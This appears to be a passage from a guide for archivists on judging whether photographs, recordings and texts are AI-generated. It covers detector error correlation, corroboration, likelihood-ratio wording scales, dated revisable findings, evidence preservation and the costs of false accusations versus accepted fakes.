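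Agreement among many tools can be just as misleading. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those 18 essays used more predictable language, which several early detectors treated as a sign of AI. Newer detectors are much better, but several can still flag a text for the same reason.

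Even a modest correlation between judges' errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten AI models judging other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, yet a unanimous vote of ten carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

Combining tools helps when they differ enough. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran four detectors and OpenAI's watermark check on 200 AI images and 200 photographs. Counting an image as AI-generated if at least one of the five tools flagged it caught 98% of the AI images but also 28% of the photographs. Requiring at least two flags caught 91.5% of the AI images and 2% of the photographs, which raised the likelihood ratio from 3.5 to about 46. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the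 2% is only four photographs, all the AI images came from one generator, and the photographs were at least twelve years old. Ali compares the approach to Scottish criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. By that standard, two detectors trained on the same pictures would be poor corroboration.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | How it fails | With time |
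|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated copies and time stamps | Did the item exist before a given model? | An independent copy with a reliable date | No early copy survives, or it lacks the disputed part | Improves, since each year brings new models that an old date rules out |
| Archival tests | Does the item fit the records around it? | Related records that a forger didn't control | Private papers have few such links | Weakens slowly as related records disappear |
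| Custody records | Who could have made or changed it? | Logs, documents and witnesses | Custody begins after the fabrication | Logs last, but witnesses forget and die |
| Sensor noise and mains hum | Did a real device record it, and when? | A nearly original file, and the device or a grid log | Compression, short recordings, photographed screens | Holds if someone keeps the file and the reference material |
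| Detectors | Does it resemble machine output? | Error rates for similar items | New generators, small edits, imitation | Weakens on new models, and may improve on old ones |
| Style and generator traces | Which model or person made it? | Samples from every plausible source | Distillation, unknown models, removed traces | May improve, if someone has saved samples |
| Company records | Did this company's model produce it? | Stored outputs and legal access | Deletion, or a model that someone ran at home | Often weakens within weeks |

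The last column affects the order of work. A letter to an AI company should go out in the first week, but identifying which model wrote a text can often wait for better tools.

When two methods conflict, they may be measuring different things. A sensor match and an AI flag are both correct if the phone used AI software to sharpen a real picture. The archivist should next check whether the file was suitable for each test, since a flag on a re-encoded file deserves little weight. Then she should look for a single history that would produce both results, such as someone photographing an AI-generated image on a monitor.

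A firm early date outweighs any detector score. If the evidence still conflicts after these checks, taking a vote or an average would only hide the conflict. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to state in their reports when contradictory results weaken or cancel the strongest one.

### Wording the finding

Forensic laboratories often translate likelihood ratios into fixed phrases so that they describe evidence of the same strength in the same words each time. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) gives an example scale in a guideline that dates from 2015. The Forensic Science Regulator's scale is more cautious at the lower end.

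| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first claim over the other | Regulator: observations if the first claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No more probable |
| 2 to 3 | Weak | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Very much more probable |
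| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Not on the scale |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Not on the scale |

Gemini's verdict of "real" on the flood photograph has a ratio of about 2.5, which would count as weak support on one scale and no help on the other. A finding should therefore name the scale it uses. It should also give the ratio, if there is one, because the Regulator forbids converting a verbal rating back into a ratio.

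The precision of the ratio depends on the data behind it. With good data, the Regulator wants ratios of ten or more given to two significant figures. With limited data, experts give only the order of magnitude. If they have only experience to go on, they use words alone and state that the opinion rests on experience. The archivist's "twenty times" for a documented deposit is a judgement, so "tens" would be more honest.

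Loose wording can also make a finding misleading. A picture that is "consistent with" a phone photograph may be just as consistent with a good fake. If a tool finds no watermark, the record can accurately state that, but "the picture has no watermark" goes beyond what the tool can establish.

"Undetermined" is a valid finding. Malinka and colleagues recommend it for the origin of a voice recording whenever no detector has been validated and calibrated for conditions like those of the case. ENFSI advises examiners who can't assign a likelihood ratio to make no evaluation. An archivist should also record why the origin is undetermined, because conflicting test results and a file too compressed to test call for different next steps. She should name anything that might settle the question, such as the uncle's phone.

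### What the record must contain

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), from a US working group on digital evidence, asks examiners to take notes as they work and to report the features that support an opinion and the opinion's limits. It rules out numerical probabilities that lack a proper scientific basis. A second person with comparable training then reviews the result, and the laboratory needs a way to resolve disagreements.

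The two Czech examiners made opposite errors in a listening test, which shows why review matters. They heard 16 genuine Czech sentences and 16 from full ElevenLabs clones. One accepted every genuine sentence but missed 12 of the clones. The other caught all 16 clones but called 11 genuine sentences synthetic. They reported low certainty for nearly all of their mistakes in this test, so recording how sure each examiner was would have alerted readers to possible errors.

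For a detector, the archive's log already includes the tool, version, date, threshold and score. The finding should also state which labels counted as a flag, because that choice can greatly change the error rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and GPTZero's low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. A finding recorded only as "GPTZero: positive" leaves unclear whether those results were counted.

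The record should also state what the examiner knew. SWGDE recommends keeping irrelevant information from her, such as any debts the nephew may have.

### Adding a later finding

ENFSI treats the background information in a case as provisional and wants every evaluative report to warn that new information may change the conclusion. An archive can put this into practice by dating each finding and adding new ones beneath it. For the flood photograph, two entries might read:

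1. 14 September 2026. Did the uncle take this picture in the square in June 2016? Undetermined. The earliest copy is the nephew's email of June 2026, and a chat app had compressed the file too heavily for a sensor test. Gemini-3.8-Flash classified it as real, which gives little support. The uncle's phone or an older copy might settle the matter.
2. 3 March 2029. The picture existed by June 2016. The uncle's sister has found the email in which he sent it to her, and the provider's signature is valid. This rules out a modern image generator but not ordinary editing. It replaces the finding of 2026, which stays on file.

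The first entry was justified by the evidence available at the time, and someone may have cited it in a book or a court filing. If the archivist deleted it, that person could not tell why the catalogue now has a different finding. The catalogue can show the latest finding first, with links to the earlier ones.

A finding may also need revising when outsiders learn something new about a tool. OpenAI announced its image watermark on 19 May 2026, so an examiner in June might have given no weight to a missing watermark in a picture from late April. Ali then checked 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X that April. None of the 145 posted before 25 April carried the watermark, but 36 of the 55 posted from that day onwards did. For a picture posted on 27 April, a missing watermark is therefore modest evidence that the model didn't make it. An archive that had recorded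 "no watermarks before May" as a reason for its conclusions could find every one that relied on that assumption.

### What to keep for a re-examination

Much of what a future examiner needs will be gone unless somebody saves it now:

- The original file as it arrived, with its hashes and time stamps, and any earlier or better copy.
- The comparison material, such as the uncle's other pictures, undisputed letters and the genuine items used to measure false alarms.
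- The detector itself, if it is open-weight, with the software needed to run it. A commercial tool will change or vanish, so the archive can only save its full output. It makes sense to run an open detector as well, even a weaker one, because people can repeat that test exactly.
- Sample outputs of current models, with the prompts, settings and dates. Murray and Sternfeld note that it is often impossible to recreate an exact output of a generative model, even before its maker retires it.
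- Company logs and account exports, where the law and the people concerned allow it, with the request as well as the reply. If privacy rules out the full text, a company's dated confirmation of a match is still worth having.
- The notes, including the prior, any dissent and the tests that found nothing.

It is easy to overlook the need to keep old detector versions. Suppose a 2026 tool does not flag a letter as AI-generated, but its 2031 successor does. If the archive can still run the old tool, it can test both on the same letters of known origin and learn whether the new one catches more AI-generated letters or just flags more letters regardless of origin. Without the old version, the archive cannot run this test and has no way to choose between the two results.

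### False accusations and accepted fakes

How sure the archivist has to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let A be the harm of calling a genuine item fake, F the harm of accepting a fake, and p the probability that the item is synthetic. Calling the item fake does less expected harm than accepting it when (1 − p) × A is less than p × F, or equivalently, when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed A / F. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) sets out the same comparison in logarithms and keeps the examiner's measure of the evidence separate from the decision.

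If a false accusation is 20 times as harmful as an accepted fake, an accusation requires odds above 20 to 1 that the picture is AI-generated, or a probability of about 95%. The storm picture, at 83%, falls well short. Accusing the donors of 100 such pictures would wrong about 17 of them. But a newsroom that can leave a picture out does little harm if it is wrong, so 83% is enough for that decision. A tool's overall accuracy isn't enough to make either decision because, as Ali points out, it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

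A false accusation harms a particular person and is hard to take back, because many people will remember only the accusation, whatever a review concludes. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI.

An archive and a court need different thresholds for accepting an item as genuine. Accepting a fake usually does damage more slowly than rejecting a genuine item. A forged letter in an archive may mislead historians for decades, but they can correct the error if the file and the notes survive. In a criminal trial, accepting a fake can be the worse error. If the prosecution's recording is fake, accepting it may send an innocent person to prison, though rejecting a genuine recording may fail a victim.

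An archive can usually avoid both mistakes by keeping the item and recording its origin as undetermined. That label can still hurt an honest donor if theirs is the only family collection with a warning. The archive could instead use the same neutral sentence for every private donation it has not been able to confirm, such as "The date and origin are as stated by the donor."
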